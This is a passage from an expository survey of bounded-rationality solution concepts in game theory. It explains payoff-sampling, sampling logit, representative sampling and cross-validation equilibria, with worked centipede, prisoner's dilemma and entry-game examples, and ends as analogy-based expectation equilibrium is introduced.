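Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, narrow the class further by adding axioms that treat players and actions symmetrically, and get a concept between regular and logit equilibrium. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, show that the only solution concepts that meet two conditions are Nash equilibrium, logit equilibrium and refinements of these. The first condition is that when players play two unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs, playing each game as if it were the only one is a valid solution of the combined game. The second is that players never choose an option with a higher expected payoff less often than one with a lower expected payoff.

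The logit formula meets the condition on unrelated games because exp(λ(u + v)) = exp(λu) × exp(λv), so the probability of a pair of choices is the product of the separate probabilities. Luce's rule does not meet it, since (u + v)^λ does not factor this way. A researcher who uses Luce's rule to get one λ for both centipede games has to accept that players' choices in one game may depend on their payoffs in another.

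## Payoff-sampling equilibrium: trying each plan a few times

A player with quantal responses makes mistakes, but how often she makes each one depends on the true expected payoffs, and so on how everyone else actually plays. In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998), players instead learn about payoffs by trial and error. The paper's example is a newcomer to town choosing a route to work. She knows that other people use the roads, but not which roads are congested, so she drives each route once or a few times and then keeps to the one that went best. She may reject the best route because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she settles on a route, she becomes part of the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

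### The procedure and its fixed point

Take a game in which two players have the same options, and write u(a, b) for the payoff from option a against option b. Let α(a) be the probability that a player uses option a. A newcomer tries each option once, each time against a new opponent whose choice follows α, and adopts the option that paid the most. If several options tie, she picks one of them at random. Write w(a, α) for the probability that a comes out best. An S(1)-equilibrium is a distribution α for which

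w(a, α) = α(a) for every option a.

Suppose that option a pays 2 against a and 4 against b, while option b pays 3 against a and 1 against b. If players use a with probability p and try each option once, a pays more when it is tried against b, or when it is tried against a and b is tried against b. The equilibrium condition is p = (1 − p) + p(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.62. In the Nash equilibrium, p is 0.75.

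An S(1)-equilibrium always exists. Each w(a, α) is a polynomial in the probabilities, so w maps the set of distributions continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. The definition and the proof also work for games where players have different options, with one distribution for each player.

Osborne and Rubinstein give two interpretations. In the first, the trials are real. People keep joining and leaving a large population, each newcomer tries each option once, and in equilibrium the newcomers' choices have the same distribution as those of the people already there. In the second, the trials take place in the player's mind. She pieces together what each option leads to from similar games, from watching others or from what she learned at school. Her impressions are random, but each possible result of an option comes to mind as often as it occurs. If newcomers instead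 watched how other people's choices turned out, nobody would learn about an option that nobody uses. This problem arises in representative sampling equilibrium, in which players see popular moves more often.

With one trial per option, only the order of the payoffs matters, so changing their sizes without changing their order has no effect. With K > 1 trials of each option, the player adopts the one with the highest total, so the sizes matter too. An S(K)-equilibrium is a distribution over options in which each option's probability equals its chance of having the highest total.

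### Giving books away

Two players have two books each. Each player values each of her own books at 1 and each of the other player's at 3, and decides how many to give away, with no promise of getting any back. A player who gives *a* books and receives *b* gets 2 − *a* + 3*b*.

| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Gives 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Gives 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

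Giving nothing is better than giving one or two books whatever the other person does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to give nothing. This is also an S(1)-equilibrium, but there is another in which players give no books with probability 0.52, one with probability 0.28 and two with probability 0.20. For example, a newcomer might get 7 when she gives one book to a generous partner, and 2 when she gives nothing to a partner who also gives nothing. She concludes that giving a book is better. If she had tried both options with the same partner, she would have seen that giving nothing always earns more.

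Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a player is never more likely to choose a dominated option than one that dominates it. A player with only two options and one opponent never uses a strictly dominated option. In some games, sampling selects among Nash equilibria. Suppose a seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3 for a good that is worth 4 to the buyer, while the buyer names the most she will pay. Trade at any of the three prices is a Nash equilibrium, but in the only S(1)-equilibrium both name 3. The buyer loses nothing by agreeing to pay up to 3, and the seller can then charge that much.

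### More trials

As K grows, each option's average result gets closer to its expected payoff, and any limit of S(K)-equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that some option kept a positive probability in the limit while another had a higher expected payoff. The chance of the worse option getting the higher total, and so of being chosen, would go to zero, which is a contradiction.

The converse is false. In one counterexample, option T always pays 1. Option M pays 1 against T, 0 against M and 2 against B, and option B pays 1 against T, 2 against M and 0 against B. Any strategy that gives M and B equal probability is a Nash equilibrium strategy, including playing T for certain. If K is large, T beats M in about half of comparisons and, independently, beats B in about half, so T comes out best about a quarter of the time. The S(K)-equilibria therefore approach (1/4, 3/8, 3/8). Players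 who test their options move away from T because it is never strictly better than the alternatives on average.

More careful testing can also make everyone worse off. Suppose options A and B both pay 0 against A, while against B, A pays 2 and B pays 1. In the S(1)-equilibrium, players choose A with probability 0.59 and earn 0.66 on average. As K grows, everyone learns that A is better, and average earnings fall to zero.

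### Procedural equilibrium

Osborne and Rubinstein also define a broader concept, procedural equilibrium. Against a given distribution of opponents' choices, each option is a lottery over payoffs. A choice procedure C takes the list of lotteries and assigns a probability to each one. A distribution α is a C-procedural equilibrium if applying C to the lotteries that α generates returns α. Testing each lottery K times is one such procedure. Luce's rule and the logit formula also qualify, since they depend only on the lotteries' expected payoffs.

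Nash equilibrium does not fit this framework. In one game, option a always pays 1, while b pays 1 against a and 0 against b. In another, b always pays 1, while a pays 0 against a and 1 against b. The first game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players choose a, and in the second both choose b. In each equilibrium, a player faces two options that both pay 1 for certain, so no procedure that looks only at those lotteries could choose a in one game and b in the other. Nash equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to make the other player's choice optimal.

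### Whole plans in a game tree

Osborne and Rubinstein apply S(1) to trees by letting players try each whole plan in the reduced strategic form. In the entry game, let p be the probability that player 1 stays out and q the probability that player 2 plans to fight. Player 1 gets 1 from staying out, 0 from entering if player 2 fights, and 2 from entering otherwise. Staying out therefore does better exactly when player 2 fights in the trial of entering, so p = q. Fighting does better for player 2 if player 1 stays out in the trial of fighting and enters in the trial of accommodating. If player 1 stays out in both trials, the plans tie and player 2 chooses each with probability 1/2. This gives q = p(1 − p) + p²/2 = p − p²/2. Since p = q, both must be zero, so the only S(1)-equilibrium is the subgame-perfect one.

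The same calculation works when player 2 cannot tell small entry from large. Staying out now does best in player 1's sample only if both kinds of entry meet a fight, so p = q², and again q = p − p²/2. The only solution is p = q = 0, with player 1 entering large, so S(1) removes the empty threat without specifying any beliefs.

With more trials, however, the threat to fight can again deter entry. Suppose staying out of the entry game gives player 1 a payoff of 1.50. With one trial of each plan, entry is still the only equilibrium outcome, because the order of the payoffs is the same. But if the number of trials K is large, there is another equilibrium in which player 1 almost always stays out. Player 2 then hardly ever meets an entrant in her trials, so her two plans nearly always tie and she plans to fight about half the time. Entering therefore gives player 1 an average payoff of 1, and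 over many trials player 1 almost never sees it average more than the 1.50 from staying out.

In the two-move centipede, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 plan to stop. Player 1 gets 1 by stopping, and by continuing he gets 0 if player 2 stops and 2 if she continues, so p = q. If player 1 continues, player 2 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, and if he stops, she gets 0 whatever her plan. Stopping comes out best for her if its trial meets an opponent who continues, and it ties if both trials meet opponents who stop. The equilibrium condition is

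p = 1 − p + p²/2,

so p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Play ends at the first move 59 percent of the time, at the second 24 percent, and at (2,2) 17 percent.

The result depends on how player 2 breaks ties. Sandholm and colleagues point out that if she stops whenever her plans tie, the only solution is for both players to stop for certain. As K grows, player 1's probability of stopping approaches 1 under either rule, but player 2's probability approaches 1/2 if she breaks ties at random. If she planned to stop noticeably more than half the time, player 1 would continue so rarely that she would nearly always get 0 in every trial of both plans and choose between them at random. With random tie-breaking, the limit is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, whereas limits of agent quantal response equilibria are always sequential equilibria.

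In longer centipedes, stopping at once becomes rare even with one trial. Suppose each player has T chances to take and so T + 1 plans, and let p and q now be the probabilities of taking at the first chance. For player 1, taking at once comes out best only if the trials of all his other plans meet a player 2 who takes at her first chance, so p = q^T. If p did not go to zero as T grew, q would have to approach 1. But player 2's plan to take at her first chance can come out best only if its trial meets an opponent who passed, or if all T + 1 of her trials meet opponents who took at once and she picks that plan in the tie. Hence

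q ≤ 1 − p + p^(T+1)/(T + 1),

and this bound stays below 1 unless p goes to zero.

For the four-move centipede, solving the S(1) conditions numerically gives these probabilities:

| | Takes at first chance | Takes at second chance | Never takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Player 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

About 11 percent of games end at move 1, 29 percent at move 2, 33 percent at move 3 and 16 percent at move 4. In the remaining 10 percent, nobody takes.

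Osborne and Rubinstein themselves doubt that this resolves the centipede's paradox. Player 2 sometimes prefers to continue because her trial of continuing met an opponent who continued, while her trial of stopping met one who had already stopped. Her plan matters only if player 1 continues, so she learns nothing about stopping from that second trial, but she still compares the two payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that the concept makes sense here only if neither player understands the structure of the game. This objection is serious if the players can see the game tree, but weaker if they know only what each plan earned.

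### Trying moves instead of plans

Suppose players instead try out moves when they have to make them. This restores the backward-induction solution, for any number of trials, in games where players see all earlier moves and there are no chance events or ties between payoffs.

The argument is by induction from the end of the tree. At a last decision point, each move leads to one fixed payoff, so the player learns which move is best by trying each once, and she chooses it for certain. A player at the preceding decision point then meets the same continuation each time she tries a given move, so one trial again reveals its true payoff. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start. In the two-move centipede, both players therefore stop, as in the sequential equilibrium.

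Chance events break the argument because a trial may be lucky or unlucky. If a player can have 1 for certain or a coin toss between 0 and 3, she rejects the coin toss half the time after one trial of each, although it pays 1.50 on average. Ties break it too, because an indifferent player chooses at random, so those who move earlier get varying results. When a player cannot tell where she is in the tree, the results of her trials also depend on how often play reaches each point in her information set. If play never reaches that set, the definition must say where the trials start. Sequential equilibrium needs consistent beliefs for the same reason.

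### Which equilibria survive small disturbances

Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, turned the story about newcomers into a dynamic process. People leave the population at a constant rate, and newcomers who have tried every option once replace them. The share of people using option a then changes at the rate

w(a, α) − α(a),

which is zero for every option exactly when α is an S(1)-equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the population stays near it after a small disturbance.

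In the book exchange, the equilibrium in which nobody gives anything is unstable. Suppose a small share ε of people give books. A newcomer gives something in two of her trials, and she may meet a giver in either one. If she does, she gets at least 3, more than the 2 she probably got by giving nothing. About 2ε of newcomers therefore become givers, and the share of givers grows. The equilibrium with probabilities 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 is stable, and in Sethi's simulation a population that starts with 2 percent givers soon reaches it.

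Sethi generalizes the argument. A strict Nash equilibrium is one in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. In a two-player game, such an equilibrium is unstable if, whenever the opponent deviates, at least two of the player's other options would give a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. With three or more players, one such option is enough, because each trial involves at least two opponents and so has about twice the chance of meeting a deviator.

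Even an efficient equilibrium can be unstable. In the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity in Games*, Sethi (2019) considers three people who each keep or contribute one unit, where every unit contributed pays μ to each of them. If μ is above 1, contributing is best for each person and for the group. Yet in the stable equilibrium 28 percent of people contribute nothing. A contributor who meets one free rider gets 2μ, while a free rider who meets two contributors gets 1 + 2μ, so newcomers who have both experiences decide to contribute nothing.

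In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting if newcomers try each action once. A newcomer then chooses to cooperate only if the trial of cooperation meets a cooperator and the trial of defection meets a defector. This has probability p(1 − p) if a share p of the population cooperates, so p falls at the rate p². Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) show in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that a second trial of each action can reverse this. With the payoffs used earlier (10 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 14 and 0 if only one defects), a newcomer who cooperates twice and meets one cooperator gets a total of 10, while defecting against two defectors gives 8. If cooperators are rare, the chance of meeting one in two attempts is about 2p, so cooperation spreads until about 28 percent of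 people cooperate. With three trials, meeting one cooperator still gives 10, but defecting against three defectors gives 12, and everyone ends up defecting.

Arigapudi and colleagues set the payoffs to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They prove that for any K ≥ 2, the population converges to a cooperation rate between 28 and 50 percent if the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector are both below 1/(K − 1). Within that range of payoffs, the rate rises with K.

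These stability results concern simultaneous-move games. Sethi (2021), in *Stable sampling in repeated games*, applies the same approach to finitely repeated games, including cooperation and coordination problems.

### Sampling in the centipede over time

Sandholm and colleagues study a family of processes called best experienced payoff dynamics. From time to time, a player reconsiders her plan. She tests each plan in some set a fixed number of times, always against new opponents, and switches to the one with the highest total payoff. The processes differ in which plans players test, how many times they test each one, and how they break ties. If players test every plan and break ties at random, the rest points of the process are exactly the S(K)-equilibria.

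For the centipede, Sandholm and colleagues mainly break ties in favour of the plan that stops earliest, which is the rule most favourable to backward induction. The backward-induction solution is then a resting point, but with one trial per plan and at least three moves in the game, any disturbance moves the population away from it. In the four-move game, suppose that a share ε of each population uses each of the two plans that begin by passing. A second mover who tests the plan of never taking meets an opponent who passes with probability 2ε. If he passes, she adopts that plan, because her tests of the other plans almost certainly meet opponents who take at once. About 2ε of those who reconsider therefore adopt the plan, while only ε already use it, so its share grows.

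At any other resting point, over 96 percent of games end in one of the last five endings, however long the game is. The proof alternates between the two populations. Suppose the game has an even number of moves. At least 43 percent of second movers wait until their last move or never take. A first mover adopts a plan that stops before his last move only if his trials of both more patient plans meet second movers from the other 57 percent. This has a chance of at most 0.57², so at least 67 percent of first movers wait until their last move or never take. A second mover stops before her last two moves only if three trials all meet first movers from the remaining group, which happens at most 3.5 percent of the time. One more step shows that more than 99.99 percent of first movers wait until at least their second-to-last move.

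Sandholm and colleagues calculated the resting points exactly for games of up to six moves and numerically for games of up to twenty. Each game had exactly one resting point besides the backward solution, and it was stable. Its proportions barely depend on the length of the game, and for the four-move game they are close to those in the table above. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation in the Centipede game*, still find high cooperation when each player compares her current plan with one other picked at random, instead of testing all her plans.

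With more trials, the backward-induction solution remains unstable as long as there are fewer trials than moves in the game, or equally many if the number of moves is even. In Sandholm and colleagues' version of the game, each pass costs the passer 1 and gives the opponent 3. A first mover who always passes loses 1 in each trial against an opponent who takes at once. In a game with an even number of moves d, he gains d against an opponent who also always passes. If he meets one such opponent in K trials and the rest take at once, his total is d − (K − 1), which exceeds the zero he gets by stopping at once as long as K is at most d. Payoffs grow faster in the four-move dollar game, where an opponent who never takes gives the first mover 6.40, and the same calculation gives a limit of 30 trials.

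Beyond the limit, the backward solution is stable only in a narrow sense. In the four-move game with up to 100 trials, less than 0.01 percent of possible starting points lead to it. If 0.2 percent of first movers change their plans, the population leaves it.

Cooperation persists because the differences in average payoffs are small compared with the random variation in the samples. At the equilibrium for 32 trials, second movers average 2.21 per game if they take at their last chance and 2.00 if they never take. The difference between the two sample averages over 32 trials has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never taking appears better about 28 percent of the time.

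For most numbers of trials above 34, the population cycles instead of settling down. The share of first movers who pass at the first move varies between 50 and 83 percent with 50 trials, between 28 and 70 percent with 100, and between 16 and 45 percent with 200. An S(K)-equilibrium still exists, but the population moves away from it. Sandholm and colleagues therefore warn against relying on an equilibrium just because a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it exists, and they extend the warning to logit equilibrium.

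In the companion paper *Stability for best experienced payoff dynamics*, Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo find that the processes need not eliminate dominated options except as the number of trials becomes large. This makes them a poor model of players who know their payoffs and can work out which options are dominated. But the processes require very little information, so they suit players who see only their own earnings. One play of a game tree shows only the path the players took, so a player who wanted to learn her opponents' plans would have to guess what they would have done elsewhere in the tree. A player who only compares what her own plans earned doesn't have to guess.

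### Logit responses to a sample of opponents

In other models, players sample the opponents' actions instead of their own payoffs. A player who knows the payoff table observes k opponents and works out what each of her options would have earned against them. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, combines this with quantal response. The player treats the sample as representative of the population and applies the logit formula to the resulting payoffs. A sampling logit equilibrium is a distribution x with

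x_i = Σ_z Pr(z | x) · exp(λF_i(z/k)) / Σ_j exp(λF_j(z/k)),

where z is the list of how many sampled opponents chose each option, F_i(z/k) is option i's average payoff against the sample, and λ is the rationality parameter (Osawa writes 1/η). Brouwer's theorem again guarantees existence. As k grows, the formula approaches ordinary logit equilibrium. As λ grows with k fixed, it approaches exact best replies to small samples, a concept that Osborne and Rubinstein proposed in 2003.

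In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, defecting earns 4 more than cooperating whether the opponent cooperates or defects. A player who samples actions compares both options against the same opponents, so defection looks better by 4 in every sample, and the player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(4λ)) whatever the sample size. Sampling payoffs can make cooperation look better, because the player tries each option against separately drawn opponents. With two trials of each option, 28 percent of players cooperate.

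Osawa finds that sampling errors add noise and also favour some options over others. With large samples, the equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game with slightly altered payoffs. One alteration, the variance premium, favours options whose estimated payoffs vary more from sample to sample. The other, the curvature premium, arises when payoffs are nonlinear in the population shares, so it is absent when players meet in random pairs.

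For example, suppose a safe option pays 3 and a risky one pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the opponent. The risky option pays 1 less on average, so with λ = 1 a fully informed player chooses it with probability 0.27. A player who has seen one opponent estimates its payoff as either 4 or 0 and chooses it with probability 0.73 or 0.05, an average of 0.39. With four observations the average is 0.30. A good sample raises the probability by more than a bad sample lowers it, because the probability was already low.

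Small samples can also narrow down the set of equilibria. Osawa proves that if each player observes only one opponent, there is exactly one sampling logit equilibrium and the population converges to it from any starting point. The same holds with two observations if there are only two options. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The Nash equilibria include everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B. A does better than B against any sample of two that includes at least one A. So if λ is large and a share x of the population chooses A, nearly 1 − (1 − x)² of the players who reconsider choose it. This is more than x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so almost everyone ends up choosing A as λ grows.

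## Representative sampling equilibrium: learning from what others did

A newcomer might drive every route to work the same number of times to compare them, but few people choose a hotel that way. They ask friends or read reviews, and they hear more about the popular hotel because more people have stayed there. In *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice*, Danenberg and Spiegler (2025) model this by making each sample match the shares of people choosing each option. If a share q of people choose option B and the rest choose A, a sample of n experiences contains nq of B and n(1 − q) of A. With ten experiences and q = 0.6, that makes six of B and four of A.

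As in S(K)-equilibrium, people choose the option with the better average and ignore the chance that a small sample has misled them. In a representative sampling equilibrium (RSE), their choices have the same frequencies as the choices in the sample. The make-up of a real sample of n people would vary, and nq need not be a whole number. Danenberg and Spiegler therefore treat the fixed proportions as an approximation and assume that sample averages follow a normal distribution.

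### Why rarity helps the worse option

Take one person who chooses between A and B, where B pays t more on average. Measure payoffs in units of the standard deviation of a single experience. The average of nq experiences of B then has variance 1/(nq), and that of A has variance 1/(n(1 − q)). The difference between the two averages has mean t and variance

1/(nq) + 1/(n(1 − q)) = 1/(nq(1 − q)).

B looks better whenever this difference is positive. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the equilibrium condition is

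q = Φ(t√(nq(1 − q))).

The equation has exactly one solution when t is positive, because B then looks better more than half the time, so q is above 1/2, where the right-hand side falls as q rises. If everyone chose B, nobody would observe A. Danenberg and Spiegler assume that an option without observations looks better than any given number half the time, so q = 1 is never an equilibrium.

With t = 1 and n = 30, people choose the better option with probability 0.925. If they saw 15 experiences of each option, the probability would be Φ(t√n/2), or 0.997. The difference arises because people see few experiences of A, the worse option, so their impression of it is noisy, and noise can only help an option that would lose an accurate comparison. This resembles the variance premium in Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium, but here an option's unpopularity makes people's impression of it noisier.

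Larger samples correct the mistake very slowly.

| Sample size n | Choose the worse option (RSE) | Observations of the worse option | Choose the worse option (equal sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5% | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 3.4 | 0.00003% |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 6.3 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 9.6 | practically zero |

When the sample size n grows from 100 to 10,000, the number of observations of the worse option less than triples, because people choose that option less often. This number grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so the error rate falls a little more slowly than 1/n, whereas under equal sampling it falls exponentially. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that for every positive exponent k, the probability of choosing the better option is below Φ(½nᵏ) once n is large enough. Under equal sampling with t = 1, this probability equals Φ(½n^(1/2)).

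Because the formula multiplies t by √n, larger payoff differences also reduce mistakes slowly. Doubling t from 1 to 2 at n = 30 raises the probability of choosing B from 0.925 to 0.970. The same doubling would raise a logit player's probability from 0.925 to 0.993.

More specific data can lead to worse choices. Suppose B is better by t = 0.6 for half the population and by t = 0.1 for the other half, and everyone sees n = 9 experiences. If the sample comes from the whole population, people choose B 67.8 percent of the time. If each half sees only its own members' experiences, they choose B 66.7 percent of the time. The first group loses the observations of A that the second group supplied, so its members judge A less accurately and choose it more. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that dividing people into finer groups of similar types always has this effect as long as t√n is below 2 for everyone.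 They do not settle whether it holds for larger differences.

Danenberg and Spiegler also consider a person who knows that small samples are unreliable. She starts by believing that each option is worth about 0, and she pulls each sample average towards 0, more strongly when it rests on fewer observations. This version can have several equilibria even if the options are identical. Suppose both are really worth 2, and an average of n observations has variance 1. An even split is an equilibrium, but so is a split in which 94 percent choose one option. People discount the few good reports about the unpopular option, which keeps it unpopular. The person in this version is still not fully rational, because she ignores what other people's choices reveal about what they learned.

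### The definition for sequential games

*Representative Sampling Equilibrium* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the 2025 article, defines the concept for extensive-form games. The 2025 article gives a general definition only for symmetric two-player games with simultaneous moves.

Take a profile of behavioural strategies b and an information set I. Write m(a) and σ²(a) for the mean and variance of the mover's payoff if she plays a at I and everyone follows b afterwards. Her estimate of what a is worth is a random variable

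û(a) ~ N(m(a), σ²(a)/(n · b(a | I))),

where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The profile is an RSE if, at every information set I and for every move a there,

b(a | I) = Pr(û(a) > û(a′) for every other move a′ at I).

A move that nobody plays gets an estimate that falls below any given number with probability 1/2, as in the one-person case.

Players sample individual moves rather than whole plans, and the sample size n is the same at every information set. They need no beliefs about which node of an information set they have reached, because the payoffs they sample already average over its nodes. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies their means and standard deviations by ten, so play does not change, whereas it does change in a logit equilibrium with λ fixed.

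### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each player gets 1 if the other cooperates, and pays c, which is between 0 and 1, if she cooperates herself. Defecting is always better by c. If opponents defect with probability q, a single payoff from either action has variance q(1 − q). The estimated advantage of defecting then has mean c and variance

q(1 − q)/(nq) + q(1 − q)/(n(1 − q)) = (1 − q)/n + q/n = 1/n,

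so the only symmetric equilibrium has q = Φ(c√n). As defection spreads, payoffs vary less, which makes sampling more accurate. But players also see fewer cooperators, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 10, 4, 14 and 0, corresponds to c = 0.4. Its players cooperate 21 percent of the time with four observations, 10 percent with ten and 1.4 percent with thirty.

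Under equal sampling, only the first effect remains. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that full defection is then the only solution if nc² exceeds 8, or more than 50 observations when c = 0.4. Solving the equation numerically puts the threshold for nc² at about 0.6, which four observations exceed. The normal approximation is slightly off in such small samples, since exact counting gave 28 percent cooperation with two trials of each action and none with three.

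The approximation matters more to the claim that representative sampling sustains cooperation for every n. Danenberg and Spiegler say the approximation is good when the number of observations of an action is moderately large, but with c = 0.4 and n = 30, players see only 0.4 cooperators on average. If each player instead met 30 actual people and chose only between actions she had seen, cooperation would look better to her only if she had met a cooperator whose partner also cooperated. At the equilibrium cooperation rate of 1.4 percent, that happens to about 0.6 percent of players, so cooperation would shrink and eventually disappear. The result therefore depends on how players judge an action they have rarely or never seen.

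### When payoffs are certain

Under this definition, the two-move centipede has no RSE because no probability of continuing satisfies it at the last move. Player 2 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, with no uncertainty about either payoff. If she never continues, then by assumption continuing looks better than stopping half the time, so she should continue half the time. If she plays both moves with positive probability, both estimates are exact, so she should never continue. If she always continues, stopping looks better half the time, so she should stop half the time.

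The regularity conditions in the 2023 article don't rule this case out, because they only require every move's payoff to have a finite mean and variance, and a sure payoff of 3 has mean 3 and variance 0. The same argument applies to any finite game without chance events in which players see all earlier moves and the last player to move is not indifferent, including the four-move centipede and the entry game. The two-way entry game has no equilibrium either, since player 2's payoffs after an entry don't depend on the size of the entry. Danenberg and Spiegler prove existence for one-person choices, where they assume that every observation is noisy, but they state no existence theorem for games. The prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium because each action's payoff depends on an unpredictable opponent.

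Changing the rule for unplayed moves would not help much. If players ignored such moves, always stopping would be an equilibrium, but so would always continuing, because nobody would learn the payoff from stopping.

Adding noise to the observed payoffs does restore an equilibrium. Suppose each observation includes a normal error with standard deviation σ. Player 2's condition becomes

q = Φ(√(nq(1 − q))/σ),

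which is the one-person formula with t = 1/σ. With σ = 1 and n = 30, she stops with probability 0.925. Continuing now gives player 1 an average of 0.15, with a variance of 0.28 from her choices and 1 from the noise, while stopping gives him 1 with a variance of 1. He stops with probability 0.90.

The four-move centipede can be solved backwards in the same way. With n = 30, the probabilities of taking are as follows.

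| Noise in each observation (σ) | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| $0.10 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a lot of noise, play resembles the AQRE at λ = 1.70. As the noise disappears, the equilibria converge to the backward-induction solution, yet that solution is not an RSE of the game without noise. A researcher who applies the concept to a game tree with deterministic payoffs therefore has to choose the noise level σ as well as n, and the predictions depend heavily on σ.

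### Trust among strangers in a line

Danenberg and Spiegler's main dynamic example avoids this difficulty, because each player's payoff depends on what the next player will do. Time has no beginning or end, and a new player moves in each period. She either cooperates at cost c or defects, and she gets 1 if the next player cooperates. She sees only the two most recent actions.

In one Nash equilibrium, everyone defects regardless of what they have seen. This is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium if players respond to a past action only when it helps them predict what their successor will do. Suppose everyone responds to at most the last two actions. The successor will not see the older of the two, so the current player has no reason to respond to it. Once nobody responds to the older action, the same reasoning rules out responding to the more recent one. Cooperating then cannot influence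 anyone, so everyone defects.

Without that restriction, cooperation is possible. With c = 0.4, suppose everyone cooperates with probability 0.5 after a cooperator and 0.1 after a defector. Cooperating raises the chance of a reward by 0.4, which equals its cost, so players are indifferent and may follow the rule. This works only if the two probabilities differ by exactly 0.4, and the equilibrium concept does not explain why players would settle on such a rule.

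In the basic version of RSE, a player has n observations of what others experienced in the same situation, divided between cooperating and defecting in proportion to how often people did each. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that the only equilibrium is to cooperate with probability 1 − Φ(c√n) after every history, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocity can't be an equilibrium because if people cooperated more after someone else had cooperated, players in that situation would see more examples of cooperating, estimate more accurately how much it lowers their payoff, and cooperate less.

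In the basic version, every situation gets the same number of observations, however rarely it occurs. In both articles, Danenberg and Spiegler also study a version in which each situation's share of the sample equals the share of time play spends in it. In the 2025 article they treat this as the proper extension of RSE to the trust game. They prove that in every such equilibrium, players respond only to the latest action and cooperate more often after cooperation than after defection.

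For c = 0.4 and n = 30, the numerical solution has players cooperating 27 percent of the time after a cooperator and 14 percent after a defector. Cooperating is a mistake, because it raises the successor's cooperation rate by only 13 percentage points, which is worth less than the cost of 0.4. Players make this mistake more often after a cooperator because those situations are rarer, which makes their estimates noisier. A player there has about 1.3 observations of cooperating, compared with about 3.5 after a defector. This looks like returning a favour, although the players only compare average payoffs. Overall, they cooperate 16 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent in the basic version, because the same 30 observations are now spread across all the situations.

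Danenberg and Spiegler could not prove that cooperating is always the worse action in equilibrium, or that there is only one equilibrium, though their numerical solutions support both conjectures. They also leave open whether reciprocity survives when players remember more than two actions.

The same idea implies that players err more often at unexpected points in a game tree. In the two-move centipede with σ = 1 and n = 30, if player 2's sample shrinks in proportion to how often player 1 continues, player 2 stops with probability 0.81 instead of 0.925, and player 1 stops with probability 0.84 instead of 0.90.

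Someone with one or two observations of a situation might reasonably combine them with observations of similar situations. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026) models players who use a machine-learning program to decide when to do this. The program gets a noisy measurement of how the opponent behaves on average in each situation. It then groups situations in whatever way best predicts new data, and the player replies optimally to its prediction. Unlike in RSE, the noise is the same for common and rare situations. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

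In one example, two players see whether conditions are good or bad, each equally likely, and decide whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and returns 4/3 if conditions are good and the other player invests too. In one Nash equilibrium, both invest whenever conditions are good. Now suppose each measurement of the other player's investment rate is too high or too low by slightly more than 1/2, with equal probability. There is then an equilibrium in which each player invests only a quarter of the time in good conditions. A player needs a predicted rate of at least 3/4 to invest. When the errors for good and bad conditions have opposite signs, the program merges the two conditions and predicts 1/8. When the errors have the same sign, it keeps the conditions separate, and the prediction for good conditions is high enough only if both measurements are too high.

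## Analogy-based and cursed equilibrium: exact replies to simplified beliefs

Quantal response and payoff sampling change how players choose. In the two concepts in this section, players make exact best replies but can still do badly because their beliefs about the others are too simple. In analogy-based expectation equilibrium (ABEE), which Philippe Jehiel introduced in 2005, a player knows only how the others behave on average over groups of situations, and best-replies to those averages. In cursed equilibrium, a player overlooks how the others' actions depend on what they know.

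### Best replies to averages

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, defines ABEE for games in which everyone sees all past moves, though players may have private information from the start. Each player sorts the points where others move into groups, called analogy classes. All the points in a class must offer the same moves. Write P(h) for the probability that play reaches point h, and σ(a | h) for the probability that the mover there chooses a. The player's expectation for a class C is

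β(a | C) = Σ P(h)σ(a | h) / Σ P(h),

where both sums run over the points h in C. She believes that the others choose with these probabilities at every point in C, and her strategy is a best reply to that belief. A profile of strategies is an ABEE if each player's strategy is a best reply to the expectations that the profile itself produces.

Jehiel imagines a large population in which each person plays once. A new player sees the average past behaviour in each class and assumes, as the simplest theory that fits these averages, that behaviour is the same throughout the class. Her own play then enters the averages shown to later players. The steady states of this process are the ABEEs.

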